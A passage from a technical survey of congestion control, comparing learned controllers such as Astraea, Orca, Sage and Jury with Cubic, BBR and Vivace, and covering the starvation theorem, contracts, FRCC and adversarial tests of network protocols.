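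BBRv3 had the opposite bias. With a one-BDP buffer, the flow with the longer RTT kept more data in flight and starved the other. With four BDPs, the shares were more even. Mazilu and colleagues attribute this to the phase in which BBRv3 drains its queue, when the existing flow now slows to 0.91 of the estimated bandwidth rather than 0.75. That factor is fixed in the algorithm, so it doesn't explain why the buffer size mattered.

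When the bandwidth was varied, Astraea was the fairest of the six controllers within its training range but less fair outside it. Mazilu and colleagues give that range as 40 to 100 Mbps, whereas Astraea's designers give 40 to 160 Mbps. Vivace was unfair on slow links, probably because its trials are noisy when an interval contains few packets.

#### Several bottlenecks

Real paths can cross more than one full link. Mazilu and colleagues put three 100 Mbps bottlenecks in a row, with one flow on each, and then added a fourth flow that crossed all three. Two common standards define a fair result differently. Max-min fairness makes the smallest share as large as possible, so every flow gets 50 Mbps. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rates. If the long flow gets x Mbps, that sum is log(x) + 3·log(100 − x), which is highest at x = 25, so the other flows get 75 Mbps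 each. The long flow gets less because each Mbps it uses takes one Mbps from each of the other three.

Cubic and BBRv3 came close to proportional fairness at all buffer sizes, as did Astraea at RTTs within its training range. Long Vivace flows got much less than 25 Mbps, which Mazilu and colleagues suggest was due to the late start and the extra delay from three queues. Sage was closer to max-min fairness, but with larger buffers and RTTs of up to 60 milliseconds its long flow got more bandwidth than the short ones. Orca's long flow got less than its proportional share with small buffers and more with large ones.

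Liao and colleagues had reported near-perfect max-min fairness for Astraea with two bottlenecks. This doesn't conflict with the Sussex result, because only one of the two links in their layout carried competing traffic, and in that case both standards give the same shares.

#### Four flows

In another test, four flows using the same controller joined a link at 25-second intervals. Astraea's flows settled quickly and hardly varied between runs, but their shares weren't all equal, even with an RTT of 20 milliseconds. Four flows at that RTT are well inside Astraea's training range, so staying inside it doesn't guarantee fairness. At 200 milliseconds, the first Astraea flow kept far more than its fair share, and some Orca flows got almost nothing. Vivace was noisy but fairer than Orca or Sage.

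The trained policies had an advantage in delay. With buffers of one and four BDPs, Sage added the least delay and Astraea also kept it low, while Cubic and BBRv3 built long queues. Orca added the most delay of the three trained policies, although its reward penalises delay. At 20 milliseconds, all six controllers used most of the link. Orca did slightly worse than the rest with the smallest buffer, where it retransmitted a lot of data.

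### Flows beside Cubic

Orca was the least friendly controller when buffers were small. When one Orca flow shared a path with a growing number of Cubic flows, with a 30-millisecond RTT and a buffer of 0.2 BDP, it got close to 100 times the average Cubic flow's goodput. With a single Cubic flow, a ratio of 100 would mean 99 Mbps for Orca and 1 Mbps for Cubic, 98% less than the 50 Mbps Cubic would get beside another Cubic flow.

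Mazilu and colleagues attribute this to the shallow buffer, which overflows often. Cubic reduces its window after each loss, and Orca uses the capacity that this frees. With a shallow buffer and an RTT of 100 milliseconds, Orca dominated even when Cubic had started first.

With larger buffers, the result depended on which flow started first. In a one-BDP buffer, Orca dominated if it started first, but the shares evened out if Cubic started first. In a four-BDP buffer, an Orca flow that joined an established Cubic flow got nothing. The proposed reason is that Orca compares its current measurements with the lowest RTT and highest bandwidth it has measured. If Cubic has already filled the link and the queue, a new Orca flow can measure neither the true base RTT nor the full bandwidth, so it stays at its small share. This fits Orca's reward, which scores a latecomer's small share as full success.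 When Orca started first in the four-BDP buffer, the two flows repeatedly approached equal shares and moved apart again. Mazilu and colleagues guess that this happens because the Cubic code inside Orca reacts to each acknowledgement as usual between the policy's corrections.

Astraea yields to Cubic because its reward penalises latency. At an RTT of 100 milliseconds, a full buffer of 0.2 BDP adds 20 milliseconds of delay, and a full buffer of four BDPs adds 400. With the smaller buffer, a single Astraea flow shared the link fairly evenly with a single Cubic flow at most RTTs, but with the larger one, Cubic took the whole link at RTTs above 60 milliseconds.

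Against many Cubic flows in the small buffer, though, Astraea got at least ten times their average. Mazilu and colleagues describe this as the same aggressiveness as in the two-flow test, but their account of that test shows Astraea at its fairest in the small buffer. Astraea also started second in the two-flow test and first in the many-flow test, so the number of competitors may not be the only cause of the difference.

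Sage gave up nearly all its bandwidth to a single Cubic flow in buffers of one and four BDPs, even when it had started with most of the link and although its friendliness reward penalises this. Mazilu and colleagues repeated the one test in which Sage's designers had shown it sharing evenly. Sage again shared evenly, so that setting was unrepresentative. They attribute the yielding to the delay-based algorithms in the recordings Sage was trained on. Sage took more bandwidth as the number of Cubic flows grew. They conjecture that Sage faced few competing flows in training and may have learned to send more aggressively when competition increases.

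Vivace was friendly to Cubic in every setting and got much less than an equal share of the link when competing with a single Cubic flow. This agrees with the original Vivace tests, and Mazilu and colleagues accept Dong and colleagues' explanation.

BBRv3 got two to three times the average Cubic flow's goodput in buffers of 0.2 and one BDP, and an even larger multiple in the four-BDP buffer. But when it competed with only one Cubic flow, it was friendliest in the four-BDP buffer at long RTTs. Mazilu and colleagues attribute both results to Cubic filling the queue, which distorts BBRv3's estimate of the base RTT. The same error can't by itself explain opposite outcomes, so at least one explanation is incomplete.

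### When the path itself changes

The tests so far varied the traffic but kept the path the same. In the next test, Mazilu and colleagues ran a single flow for 300 seconds and, every ten seconds, picked a new bandwidth between 1 and 100 Mbps and a new base RTT between 20 and 200 milliseconds. They repeated this 50 times with a fixed buffer of 638 KB. Few wired paths change this much this often, but low-orbit satellite networks keep changing their routes.

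Cubic used the most bandwidth, and BBRv3 used slightly less, probably because it can wait up to three seconds before it probes for new capacity. Astraea used less than half of the available bandwidth, and Sage used the least.

Astraea and Orca treat the lowest RTT measured so far as the RTT with an empty queue. If the base RTT rises from 30 to 150 milliseconds, they count the extra 120 milliseconds as queueing delay and slow down, although the queue is empty. Cubic does not use such a baseline. In one run, Orca's rate collapsed when the base RTT jumped, and it did not recover when more bandwidth became available ten seconds later. Orca, Sage and Astraea were also never trained with a changing base RTT.

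The ranking changed under random loss. Mazilu and colleagues fixed the RTT at 100 milliseconds and picked a new bandwidth and a new loss rate between 0 and 5% every ten seconds. Cubic slowed to a fraction of the available rate, as expected. BBRv3's rate also collapsed, because the average loss of 2.5% was above its 2% limit. Orca, Sage and Astraea did slightly better than in the previous test, and Vivace did better than all three. The case for a trained policy over Cubic therefore depends on whether the path has random loss or a shifting RTT.

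### Conflicts with the designers' papers

Dong and colleagues proved that Vivace senders converge to equal rates, but Mazilu and colleagues found that senders with different RTTs do not. The Sussex team could not obtain the full proof and was unsure whether it assumes equal RTTs. The Vivace paper has no experiment with unequal RTTs.

The Astraea paper tested five flows with RTTs from 40 to 200 milliseconds and reported that Vivace's fairness was comparable to Astraea's. The buffer was one BDP at the longest RTT, or 2.5 MB. The Sussex buffers were multiples of the BDP at 20 milliseconds, and the largest held only 1 MB. The larger buffer in the Astraea test might explain why the results disagree. The spread of RTTs probably doesn't, because the Sussex tests included the same fivefold difference and Vivace was unfair there too.

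In the Vivace paper's test with changing conditions, Vivace beat its competitors with RTTs of 10 to 100 milliseconds and loss of up to 1%. The Sussex test used an RTT range twice as wide and a loss range five times as wide. Vivace measures over one RTT at a time and limits each rate change, so long RTTs slow it down. Liao and colleagues tried to fix this by enlarging its step size. Vivace then converged quickly at an RTT of 120 milliseconds but hardly converged at all at 12.

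The most serious dispute is over Astraea's near-perfect fairness. Mazilu and colleagues found that the configuration files released with Astraea turn on fair queueing at the bottleneck. A router with fair queueing keeps a separate queue for each flow and serves them in turn, so flows get roughly equal shares even when some send too fast. A fairness test on such a link measures the router more than the controller. They believe fair queueing produced the original convergence results, but say they can't be certain.

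Other results in the Astraea paper suggest that fair queueing was not on throughout. On its emulated links, Aurora flows shut each other out and BBR got at least ten times Cubic's throughput, and fair queueing should have prevented both. The suspicion that it was on therefore applies to particular tests, especially the one with three Astraea flows, and only a rerun without fair queueing would settle it. In the Sussex experiment, which comes close to such a rerun, Astraea was very fair with two flows and less fair with four.

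Such conflicts are common in this field. Weyulu (2025), in *Towards a Robust and Reproducible Evaluation Framework for Congestion Control Algorithms*, reports that most attempts to reproduce published results give different outcomes, and that researchers still have not agreed on a benchmark.

The Sussex study used an emulator, which lets researchers repeat a test exactly, but the emulated links carried only a few long transfers, with no web pages, video calls or other background traffic. Sage's designers supply it only with an old, precompiled Linux kernel that would not run directly on the test machine, so Mazilu and colleagues ran it in a virtual machine. They also ran the other controllers in the virtual machine and got consistent results, so using it probably made little difference.

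The use of released models matters more, because it tests what users can download but can't separate a weak design from narrow training. Orca did far better than the Sussex results would suggest when the team behind Jury, a later controller, retrained it alongside competing flows. It averaged a Jain's index of 0.91 with three flows.

### Jury: sharing without knowing the bandwidth

In *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury*, Tian, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried to keep bandwidth sharing fair on links outside the training range. Several of them had worked on Astraea, which they retrained on links of up to 100 Mbps. Its flows then shared a 100 Mbps link almost perfectly but a 350 Mbps link badly. They attribute this to the policy's inputs, which on the faster link include a maximum throughput that never occurred in training.

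Removing the throughput inputs and retraining the policy did not work, because it then failed to converge even on its training links. Large flows have to behave differently from small ones, and the policy cannot distinguish them without those inputs.

Jury splits the task in two. Its neural network sees only changes in RTT and loss, which are roughly the same for every flow at the bottleneck. It outputs a range of possible actions, with midpoint μ and radius δ. A fixed formula then picks a point in that range according to the flow's share of the link:

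action = μ + (1 − 2 · share) · δ

Jury estimates the share from how throughput responds to a change in rate. Suppose two flows at 80 and 20 Mbps fill a 100 Mbps link, and one of them raises its rate by 10%. If the large flow does so, it sends 88 of a total of 108 Mbps and gets 81.5, a gain of 1.9%. If the small one does, it sends 22 of 102 and gets 21.6, a gain of 7.8%. If a is the factor by which the rate changed and g the factor by which throughput changed, then

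share = (a − g) / (g · (a − 1))

This gives 0.8 for the large flow and 0.2 for the small one. With μ = 0 and δ = 0.5, their actions are −0.3 and +0.3, so the large flow slows down slightly while the small one speeds up. The calculation doesn't depend on the link's speed. If the link has spare capacity, throughput rises as much as the rate does, the estimated share is zero, and every flow moves to the top of its range.

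Jury's estimates are vulnerable to noise. Jury changes its window by at most 2.5% every 30 milliseconds. The large flow sends about 200 packets in that time and the small one about 50, and after a 2.5% increase each gains about one packet. To tell 0.8 from 0.2, Jury has to detect a single packet. It therefore averages its estimates over time and caps extreme values. When the chosen action is close to zero, Jury usually replaces that action with the largest step up or down to get a clearer response. Tian and colleagues report that the remaining noise did little harm.

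They trained Jury on links of 20 to 100 Mbps with RTTs of 10 to 60 milliseconds, and retrained the other learned controllers on the same range. They ran three flows at a time on 60 emulated links of 20 to 400 Mbps, with one-way delays of 10 to 75 milliseconds and up to 0.3% random loss. Jury had the highest average Jain's index, 0.94, and 95% of its results were above 0.82. Three flows sharing a 100 Mbps link would have an index of 0.82 with a split such as 54, 30 and 16 Mbps, so the worst cases were still clearly unequal. In a test with 20 flows, half with an RTT of 30 milliseconds and half with 90, the two groups averaged 10.3 and 11.1 Mbps.

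Single-flow tests also showed how well the learned controllers performed outside their training ranges. Aurora and Orca left capacity unused above 300 Mbps, and Orca used less than 20% of the link when the delay exceeded its training range. Jury used a 10 Gbps link about as fully as BBR, with less delay. It also used over 75% of the capacity of a simulated satellite link with an RTT of 800 milliseconds.

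Jury uses changes in RTT as inputs rather than comparisons with an old minimum RTT. A jump in the base RTT should therefore disturb it only briefly, which would address the weakness that Mazilu and colleagues found in Astraea and Orca. Tian and colleagues tested Jury with bandwidth that varied during a connection, but reported no test that varied the base RTT.

The fairness argument applies only when every flow runs Jury. Jury got less than half of the link when it competed with a Cubic flow in a one-BDP buffer, but more than the other learned controllers did. Tian and colleagues say there is no guarantee that this learned friendliness carries over to other conditions. They also question whether it should, since matching Cubic on a lossy link would leave most of the link's capacity unused. Nobody has yet checked Jury as the Sussex team checked Astraea. Tian and colleagues say its code is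 public, but Mazilu and colleagues list it as unavailable and left Jury out for that reason.

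## The starvation theorem: when delay signals mislead

Most of the controllers described so far treat a rising RTT as a sign of a growing queue. But packets also wait for reasons unrelated to congestion, and a sender can't directly tell the two kinds of delay apart. In *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (2022), Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan proved that for a large class of controllers that keep queues short, there is no limit to the unfairness this can cause. They had expected some unfairness and hoped to calculate how much.

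### Jitter and delay convergence

Non-congestive jitter is variation in the RTT that isn't caused by the bottleneck queue. A WiFi device may hold acknowledgements and release them in a batch, a receiver may acknowledge only every fourth packet, and an operating system may be slow to wake a program. These effects add from a few to tens of milliseconds. In the theorem's model, two flows share one queue, but each then passes through its own source of jitter, which can delay any packet by up to D seconds without changing the order. The model assigns no probabilities to these delays, so the theorem concerns the worst possible pattern.

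Arun and colleagues define delay convergence by how a single flow behaves on an ideal path, with constant capacity C, a constant base RTT, no jitter and a buffer that never overflows. A controller is delay-convergent if

1. after some time, the RTT always stays between two values, d_min(C) and d_max(C); and
2. both d_max(C) and the width of the range, δ(C) = d_max(C) − d_min(C), have finite upper limits that hold for every capacity above some minimum.

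δ_max is the limit on the width of the delay range. Vegas settles at a constant delay, so its δ_max is zero. Vivace's trials move the RTT by at most 5% of the base RTT, or 3 milliseconds on a 60-millisecond path. Cubic, which fills the buffer, isn't delay-convergent.

### The theorem

For any deterministic, f-efficient, delay-convergent controller, any base RTT, any ratio s ≥ 1 and any jitter limit D > 2·δ_max, there is a network with two flows, each with its own starting state and jitter pattern, in which one flow gets at least s times the throughput of the other.

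A deterministic controller always responds to the same measurements in the same way. An f-efficient controller, running alone on an ideal path, eventually uses at least a fraction f of the capacity. Because f can be as low as 1%, this condition excludes little except rules such as "always use a window of ten packets".

Starvation here means that the ratio of unfairness between flows has no finite bound. A controller that could never exceed a million to one would not count as starving any flow. The link's speed can also depend on the ratio s, so the theorem does not show that a ratio of a million can occur on a home connection.

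### Four packets in a queue

Vegas shows how jitter hides the difference between a low and a high fair share. It tries to keep a fixed number of its own packets in the queue, for example four, or 48,000 bits. A flow that measures a queueing delay of d seconds therefore settles at 48,000/d bits per second. The delay is 4.8 milliseconds at 10 Mbps and 0.53 milliseconds at 90 Mbps.

Suppose two such flows share a 100 Mbps link and both use the true base RTT. Without jitter, each gets 50 Mbps and the queue adds 0.96 milliseconds. Now suppose WiFi delays every acknowledgement of the first flow by 4.27 milliseconds. If the real queueing delay is 0.53 milliseconds, the first flow measures 4.8 milliseconds and sends at 10 Mbps, while the second measures 0.53 milliseconds and sends at 90 Mbps. The two rates fill the link, so neither flow changes its rate.

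A faster link makes this worse. With the same jitter at 1,000 Mbps, the first flow gets about 11 Mbps and the second about 989. All fair shares above 100 Mbps correspond to queueing delays of less than half a millisecond, so a small error in the delay causes a large error in the rate.

### How the proof works

The general proof builds a similar situation for any controller that meets the conditions.

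1. Find two link speeds, C₁ and C₂, with C₂ at least s/f times C₁, at which the controller settles at nearly the same delay. Such a pair must exist because there are infinitely many link speeds, each s/f times the last, but only a limited range of delays. If we divide that range into small slots, two of the speeds must fall into the same slot.
2. Run one flow alone on each link and record its delays and sending rates after it settles. The delays are similar, but the second flow's throughput is at least s times the first's.
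3. Put both flows on one link of capacity C₁ + C₂, starting from their settled states. Choose each flow's jitter so that the shared queueing delay plus the jitter reproduces the delays in its recording. Because the controller is deterministic, each flow repeats its recorded rates.

The factor of two in D > 2·δ_max comes from the last step of the proof. The recorded delays all lie within a range slightly wider than δ_max. The shared queue's delay follows a weighted average of the two recordings, but the proof starts it lower by the width of that range because jitter can only add delay. To reproduce the recorded delays, the jitter then has to add between zero and twice that width.

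The slots in the first step also show a practical limit of the proof. With 100 milliseconds of possible delay, 1-millisecond slots and speeds that rise tenfold each time, the guarantee might need 101 speeds, the last of them 10¹⁰⁰ times the first. A controller that spread its delays evenly over the possible speeds might starve flows only at speeds no real link will reach. But Vegas and Copa map all high speeds to a tiny range of delays, so they can starve flows on ordinary links.

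### Vivace, BBR and Copa on a 120 Mbps link

The theorem doesn't strictly cover Vivace and BBR, because both make some choices at random, but Arun and colleagues conjecture that it extends to randomised controllers. They tested Vivace, BBR, Copa and Allegro by running pairs of flows on an emulated 120 Mbps link, where an equal share would have been 60 Mbps per flow.

| Controller | Base RTT | Difference between the two flows | Slower flow | Faster flow |
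|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivace | 60 ms | One receives acknowledgements only at multiples of 60 ms | 9.9 Mbps | 99.4 Mbps |
| BBR | 40 and 80 ms | Base RTT only, plus the test machine's own jitter | 8.3 Mbps | 107 Mbps |
| Copa | 60 ms | One has a single packet with an RTT of 59 ms | 8.8 Mbps | 95 Mbps |
| Allegro | 40 ms | One loses 2% of its packets at random | 10.3 Mbps | 99.1 Mbps |

In theory, jitter of just over 6 milliseconds is enough to starve a Vivace flow on this path. The team used 60 milliseconds because the emulator already added several milliseconds of jitter to both flows, and the test needed the flows to have different amounts. They also think the emulator is why they didn't see throughput ratios much above ten. The tests therefore confirm severe unfairness, but only the proof supports the claim that the unfairness is unlimited.

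Copa failed with the smallest disturbance. A single early packet made the flow underestimate its base RTT by 1 millisecond, so it always measured a queue that wasn't there. Even alone on the link, the flow got only 8 Mbps.

In BBR's case, jitter inflates the bandwidth estimate, so the window becomes the limit on the rate. The window is twice the estimated BDP plus a small constant α, which gives a settled rate of

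rate = α / (RTT − 2 · base RTT)

The flow with the 80-millisecond base RTT needs an RTT of slightly more than 160 milliseconds, so the queue must add slightly more than 80. The other flow then has an RTT of just over 120 milliseconds, about 40 more than twice its base RTT. Its rate stays at about α/(40 ms) however fast the link is. The test used a version of BBR older than BBRv3, but the Sussex tests found the same bias in BBRv3.

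It is unclear how often this happens on the Internet. Arun's doctoral thesis, *Verifying the Performance of Network Control Algorithms* (2023), suggests that nobody had noticed starvation because no single organisation can tell whether the controller or a lack of capacity made a connection slow.

### Why Vivace's fairness theorem still holds

Dong and colleagues' fairness proof for Vivace assumes that all senders measure the same RTT slope, with no jitter. Jitter D is then 0, so the condition D > 2·δ_max can't hold and the starvation theorem doesn't apply under the proof's assumptions.

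In the 60-millisecond test, the two Vivace flows shared a queue but received different measurements. Vivace's filter for small RTT changes helped little because, on this path, it ignores only changes of up to 0.6 milliseconds per interval, a hundredth of the jitter.

### Could a trained policy escape?

The theorem covers any rule that meets its conditions, whether hand-written or learned. A frozen policy that always gives the same output for the same inputs is deterministic. If it also uses a reasonable share of every link and settles into a narrow range of delays, it starves a flow on some path, and further training will not change that. A policy can fail to meet the conditions simply by performing badly. Aurora and Orca left capacity unused on links faster than those they were trained on, and a policy whose throughput stops growing with link capacity is not f-efficient.

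Arun and colleagues can't rule out that some statistic, perhaps a learned one, could separate real jitter from queueing. No statistic can do this in their model, because jitter there can produce the same delays as any queue, but jitter on real paths may be more regular. Simple filters such as averaging fail because jitter only adds delay, and taking minimum RTTs or maximum rates fails on some paths. A learned filter would be reliable only for the kinds of jitter it was trained on.

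Larger delay swings are a more promising route. If the controller makes the queue rise and fall by at least half the jitter, the theorem no longer applies, and the sender can get information from the timing of the swings as well as their size. But training discourages such swings. Astraea's reward, for example, penalizes both latency and instability. *Contracts* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026) adds that policies that respond to moving averages of past measurements can't create deliberate swings at all.

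Delay swings alone do not prevent starvation, either. Arun and colleagues had suggested using delay instead of loss in AIMD, so that a sender slows down whenever the delay passes a fixed threshold. Agarwal and colleagues found that this starves any flow that crosses two bottlenecks. The short flows at each bottleneck keep the delay there between half the threshold and the full threshold. The long flow's delay is the sum of the two, which is always above the threshold, so it never speeds up.

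Another option is to limit the range of speeds. If each doubling of the rate corresponds to a 10-millisecond drop in delay, 100 milliseconds of delay covers about ten doublings, about a 1,000-to-1 range. Jitter of 10 milliseconds then causes an error of at most a factor of two. Accepting errors of up to a factor of four extends the range to about a million to one. This design also does badly when flows cross several bottlenecks.

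Loss is an ambiguous signal too, so relying on it instead of delay doesn't remove the problem. The two Allegro flows shared the link fairly when both had 2% random loss, and a single flow with 2% loss filled the link. One flow starved only when the losses were unequal. Reno and Cubic looked safer in 2022, when a receiver that acknowledged four packets at a time reduced a flow's throughput by a factor of only 2.7 with Reno and 3.2 with Cubic. But Agarwal and colleagues later gave one of three Cubic flows 32 milliseconds of acknowledgement batching on a 100 Mbps link, and the other two starved.

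Routers can signal congestion explicitly by marking packets when their queues pass a threshold, and jitter can't produce such marks. Arun and colleagues conjecture that these marks would prevent starvation if senders also ignored small amounts of loss. Fair queueing would protect flows regardless of their controllers, but network operators would have to deploy it. Arun (2022), in *Congestion control algorithms are not fair*, points out that a controller immune to starvation would make that deployment unnecessary, at least where no sender is malicious.

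### Contracts

Suppose a flow sends at 1 Mbps on a 4 Mbps link. If three other flows send at 1 Mbps each, it has its fair share, but if only one other flow is present and sends at 3 Mbps, each flow's fair share is 2 Mbps. The 3 Mbps flow can imitate the traffic of the three so closely that the first flow's measurements are identical in both cases. Senders can therefore share fairly only if they all follow the same convention for inferring the fair share from their measurements.

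Agarwal and colleagues call this convention a contract. They define it as a function that maps a summary of a controller's measurements, such as average delay or loss rate, to its average steady-state sending rate when it competes only with copies of itself at one bottleneck. Reno's contract, for example, is rate ∝ 1/√(loss rate). Designers rarely choose a contract deliberately, but it determines four properties of the controller. The table compares Vegas with Swift, a data-centre controller whose contract is steeper.

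| Property | Vegas: rate ∝ 1/delay | Swift: rate ∝ 1/delay² |
|---|---|---|
| Range of link speeds if delay can vary from 0.5 to 100 ms | 200 to 1 | 40,000 to 1 |
| Congestion: growth in queueing delay from 1 flow to 100 | 100 times | 10 times |
| Robustness: error in the rate if noise doubles the delay | 2 times | 4 times |
| Fairness: a one-bottleneck flow's rate relative to a flow that crosses three | 3 times | 9 times |

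A steeper contract improves the first two properties and worsens the last two. This trade-off holds for signals that add up along a path, such as delay. If routers instead reported the largest delay at any one hop, flows that cross several bottlenecks would no longer be at a disadvantage.

Some contracts starve flows for reasons that designers can avoid. Agarwal and colleagues worked out Astraea's contract by querying its neural network for the delay at which it leaves the window unchanged. The result is close to a straight line:

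rate = C₀ · (1 − delay/S₀)

All low rates therefore correspond to delays just below S₀. If C₀ were 100 Mbps and S₀ 40 milliseconds, a fair share of 2.5 Mbps would correspond to a delay of 39 milliseconds. A flow that measured 38 milliseconds would aim for 5 Mbps, and one that measured 40 would stop sending. When four Astraea flows shared an emulated 10 Mbps link, ordinary emulator noise starved some of them. Narrow training may be part of the cause, since that link is slower than any in Astraea's training, but the contract also makes low rates sensitive to small errors in measured delay.

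Other controllers have no contract. Agarwal and colleagues ran two to eight flows at a time on links of 24, 48 and 96 Mbps, and found that Allegro and Vivace flows settled at different rates despite similar measurements. Vivace followed a consistent relation between delay and rate only on the 96 Mbps link, which agrees with its unfairness on slow links in the Sussex tests.

### What a utility function commits its designer to

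For signals that add up along a path, each contract corresponds to a utility function U. In the steady state, the gain from sending slightly faster equals the congestion signal, so U′(rate) is the contract read backwards. Vegas's contract gives a logarithm and Swift's gives a square root. A utility function of the form x^t, with t below 1, gives

rate ∝ 1 / signal^(1/(1 − t))

Vivace's exponent of 0.9 therefore implies a very steep contract. Consider a Vivace sender on a link so crowded that its own rate hardly affects the loss rate L. Its utility, x^0.9 − 11.35·x·L, is highest at

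x = (0.9 / (11.35 · L))¹⁰

This is about 940 Mbps at 4% loss, 100 Mbps at 5% and 16 Mbps at 6%. A flow with one percentage point more random loss than its neighbour could end up with a ninth of the neighbour's rate. The effect is weaker with few flows, because each flow's rate then noticeably affects the loss rate. The delay penalty doesn't help equalise the rates, because the RTT's slope is zero in a steady state however the flows divide the link.

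An exponent closer to zero, or a logarithm, would make Vivace less sensitive to noise. But either change would also narrow the range of link speeds Vivace can handle and cause more congestion as flows join.

Rewards for trained policies need the same check, although the policy may not follow the contract its reward implies. Astraea's learned contract corresponds to a utility function in which even the first bit per second is worth no more than S₀ of delay. A flow whose path has more delay than that does best by sending nothing, which is why Astraea can starve a flow that crosses two bottlenecks. With a logarithmic utility, the first bits are worth so much that a flow does best to keep sending at any finite delay. Agarwal and colleagues blame a common habit of minimising latency without working out the effect on fairness. They recommend choosing the contract before designing the rate changes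 that lead to it. For a trained policy, that means deciding before training what delay each fair share should produce, and querying the neural network afterwards to see what it learned.

### Controllers checked by a solver

The starvation theorem grew out of CCAC (the Congestion Control Anxiety Controller), a tool for checking hand-written controllers. The user writes the controller and a question about it as logical formulas, and an automated solver searches every behaviour that a model of the path allows over a limited number of time steps. The solver either finds a failure or proves that none exists within that time. Arun reports that CCAC found a case where AIMD used only half of a link despite a buffer of two BDPs, and another where several devices in a row made Copa measure a lasting queue that no single device held. CCAC also led to a modified BBR that Meta was using for most of its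 user-facing traffic by 2023. Its successor, CCmatic, generates controllers and uses CCAC to reject those that fail, but only for a single flow on the bottleneck. Both tools suit rules that fit in a few lines, and certifying neural policies requires other methods.

In *FRCC* (2026), Agarwal, Arun and Seshan used the same kind of solver to design the first controller with a proven limit on unfairness under jitter. FRCC's flows use delay to communicate how many of them there are, rather than how fast each should send. Each flow adds 10 milliseconds of queueing delay, so 40 milliseconds means four flows, whether the link runs at 10 Mbps or 10 Gbps. A 5-millisecond error in the measured delay shifts the estimated count by only half a flow. Each sender then checks whether it has its target share of the link, which is a quarter when there are four flows. It briefly enlarges its window and measures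 the extra delay, which is about 40 milliseconds if its share is right. These probes make the delay swing widely enough that the starvation theorem does not apply to FRCC.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that when two flows have equal base RTTs and their probes don't overlap, their throughput ratio settles at no more than 6.6. This bound leaves out jitter's direct effect on throughput, which could double the ratio. The solver used for the proof took too long with more than two flows, but in tests with three flows, the rates stayed roughly equal even when one flow had 128 milliseconds of acknowledgement batching.

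To provide this guarantee, FRCC converges slowly and adds considerable delay. With four flows and a 50-millisecond base RTT, it adjusts its window about once every three seconds and takes tens of seconds to reach fair shares. Many downloads would finish before then. FRCC also needs a buffer large enough to hold its queue, and it was not designed to share a link with Cubic or any other controller.

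## Searching for the conditions under which controllers fail

*(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) examines how an attacker could deliberately mislead a PCC Allegro sender, as jitter does by accident. The attacker has taken over a link on the path and can record, delay or drop packets, but can't break encryption. The attacker knows Allegro's utility function and can estimate the length of its monitor intervals from the RTT.

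### Misleading PCC with a few dropped packets

The attacker drops packets during some of Allegro's trials so that the two pairs of trials never both show the same rate to be better. Allegro then widens its trials to the limit of 5% above and below its current rate and keeps swinging between the two without reaching the right rate.

By Allegro's formula, an attacker can do this with very few drops. Suppose a sender is at 50 Mbps on an otherwise empty 100 Mbps path with a 30-millisecond RTT. It scores 50.2 at 50.5 Mbps and 49.2 at 49.5 Mbps, so it should speed up. Each trial contains about 250 packets. If the attacker drops two of them in one of the faster trials, that trial scores about 49.0, the pairs disagree, and the sender stays at 50 Mbps. Once the trial rates are 5% above and below the current rate, the attacker needs six drops in one trial, out of about 1,000 packets across all four.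 Allegro easily tolerates 0.6% loss when the losses are random, but the same number of losses concentrated in one faster trial keeps the sender at its current rate. If the attacker dropped that many packets in each of the two faster trials, the sender would slow down.

The attack works because the sender assumes that its own rate change caused the change in its score. The sender gets its evidence over the same path it is trying to measure. Encryption doesn't help, because it protects a packet's contents but doesn't let the sender tell whether a full queue or an attacker dropped the packet. Meier and colleagues compare this to the "blue boxes" of the 1960s, which people used to make free long-distance calls by playing the phone network's control tones down the line.

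Conventional senders rely on the same evidence. A single dropped packet cuts a Cubic sender's rate from 50 Mbps to 35, so anyone who can drop packets can slow Cubic with even less effort than it takes to slow PCC. However, PCC also runs a series of experiments that an attacker can target.

Several things limit the damage. The attacker has to be on the path. Allegro randomises the order of its trials and the length of its intervals, so the attacker must recognise a faster trial from slightly closer packet spacing while the trial is still running. The 5% limit also caps the swings. Meier and colleagues warn that attacking many flows with the same destination could cause large fluctuations in traffic there, but the flows would have to swing together. If 1,000 flows of 1 Mbps each did so, the total would move up and down by 50 Mbps. If each flow picked its order at random, most of the swings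 would cancel, and the total would typically be off by less than 2 Mbps. The attack is also inferred from the published algorithm, without measurements on PCC to support it.

Meier and colleagues suggest that PCC could check whether losses keep coinciding with its faster or slower trials, and could lower the 5% limit. Allegro widens its trials when it can't distinguish the scores from noise, so a lower limit would make inconclusive trials harder to resolve. More generally, they propose a separate supervisor that has a model of plausible network behaviour and restricts what the controller may do.

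### Automated searches

Meier and colleagues found their attack by reading the algorithm. A neural policy is hard to understand by reading it, and solvers such as CCAC need the whole controller written as formulas. The alternative is to run the controller under some network conditions, score how badly it does, change the conditions and try again. Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, trained a reinforcement learning agent to do this. They looked for conditions under which a protocol does badly although good performance is possible, because otherwise the agent could succeed by cutting the link.

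Later searches found many faults in conventional controllers. *CC-Fuzz* (Ray and Seshan, 2022) kept a population of 500 simulated network traces and repeatedly altered the most damaging ones. One resulting trace made BBR stall permanently. When the search varied the competing traffic instead, it found an attack close to the low-rate TCP attack, a known way to keep a Reno sender nearly idle with short bursts timed to its retransmissions. This is easier to carry out than the attack on PCC because the attacker only needs to send traffic.

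*AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) tested the real Linux code of 17 conventional algorithms. The search changed the bandwidth (1 to 100 Mbps) and latency (5 to 100 milliseconds) every 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and compared each algorithm with each of the others under two performance goals. It found damaging conditions in 448 of the 544 comparisons, and every algorithm had at least one serious weakness. In one case, latency stayed high for about a second and then fell suddenly, so later packets overtook earlier ones. A bug in Linux then made the receiver mishandle an unnecessary retransmission, and BBR stopped sending until a timeout. In other cases, BBR and Cubic ran together and either one could starve. The losing flow behaved normally for 40 to 80 seconds and then sent one packet at a time until the test ended. BBR's developers acknowledged the problem.

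Finding a failure in a learned controller doesn't distinguish it from a conventional one, so a useful comparison has to run the same search on both.

### CCLab: the same adversary for both kinds

Chen and colleagues made that comparison with CCLab. Its adversary is a reinforcement learning agent that observes the connection and acts at every step. They trained a separate adversary against each controller. The learned controllers were Orca and Canopy, and Canopy's training includes formal proofs about its behaviour. All tests used a single flow on an emulated link with a fixed delay of 10 milliseconds and a buffer of two BDPs.

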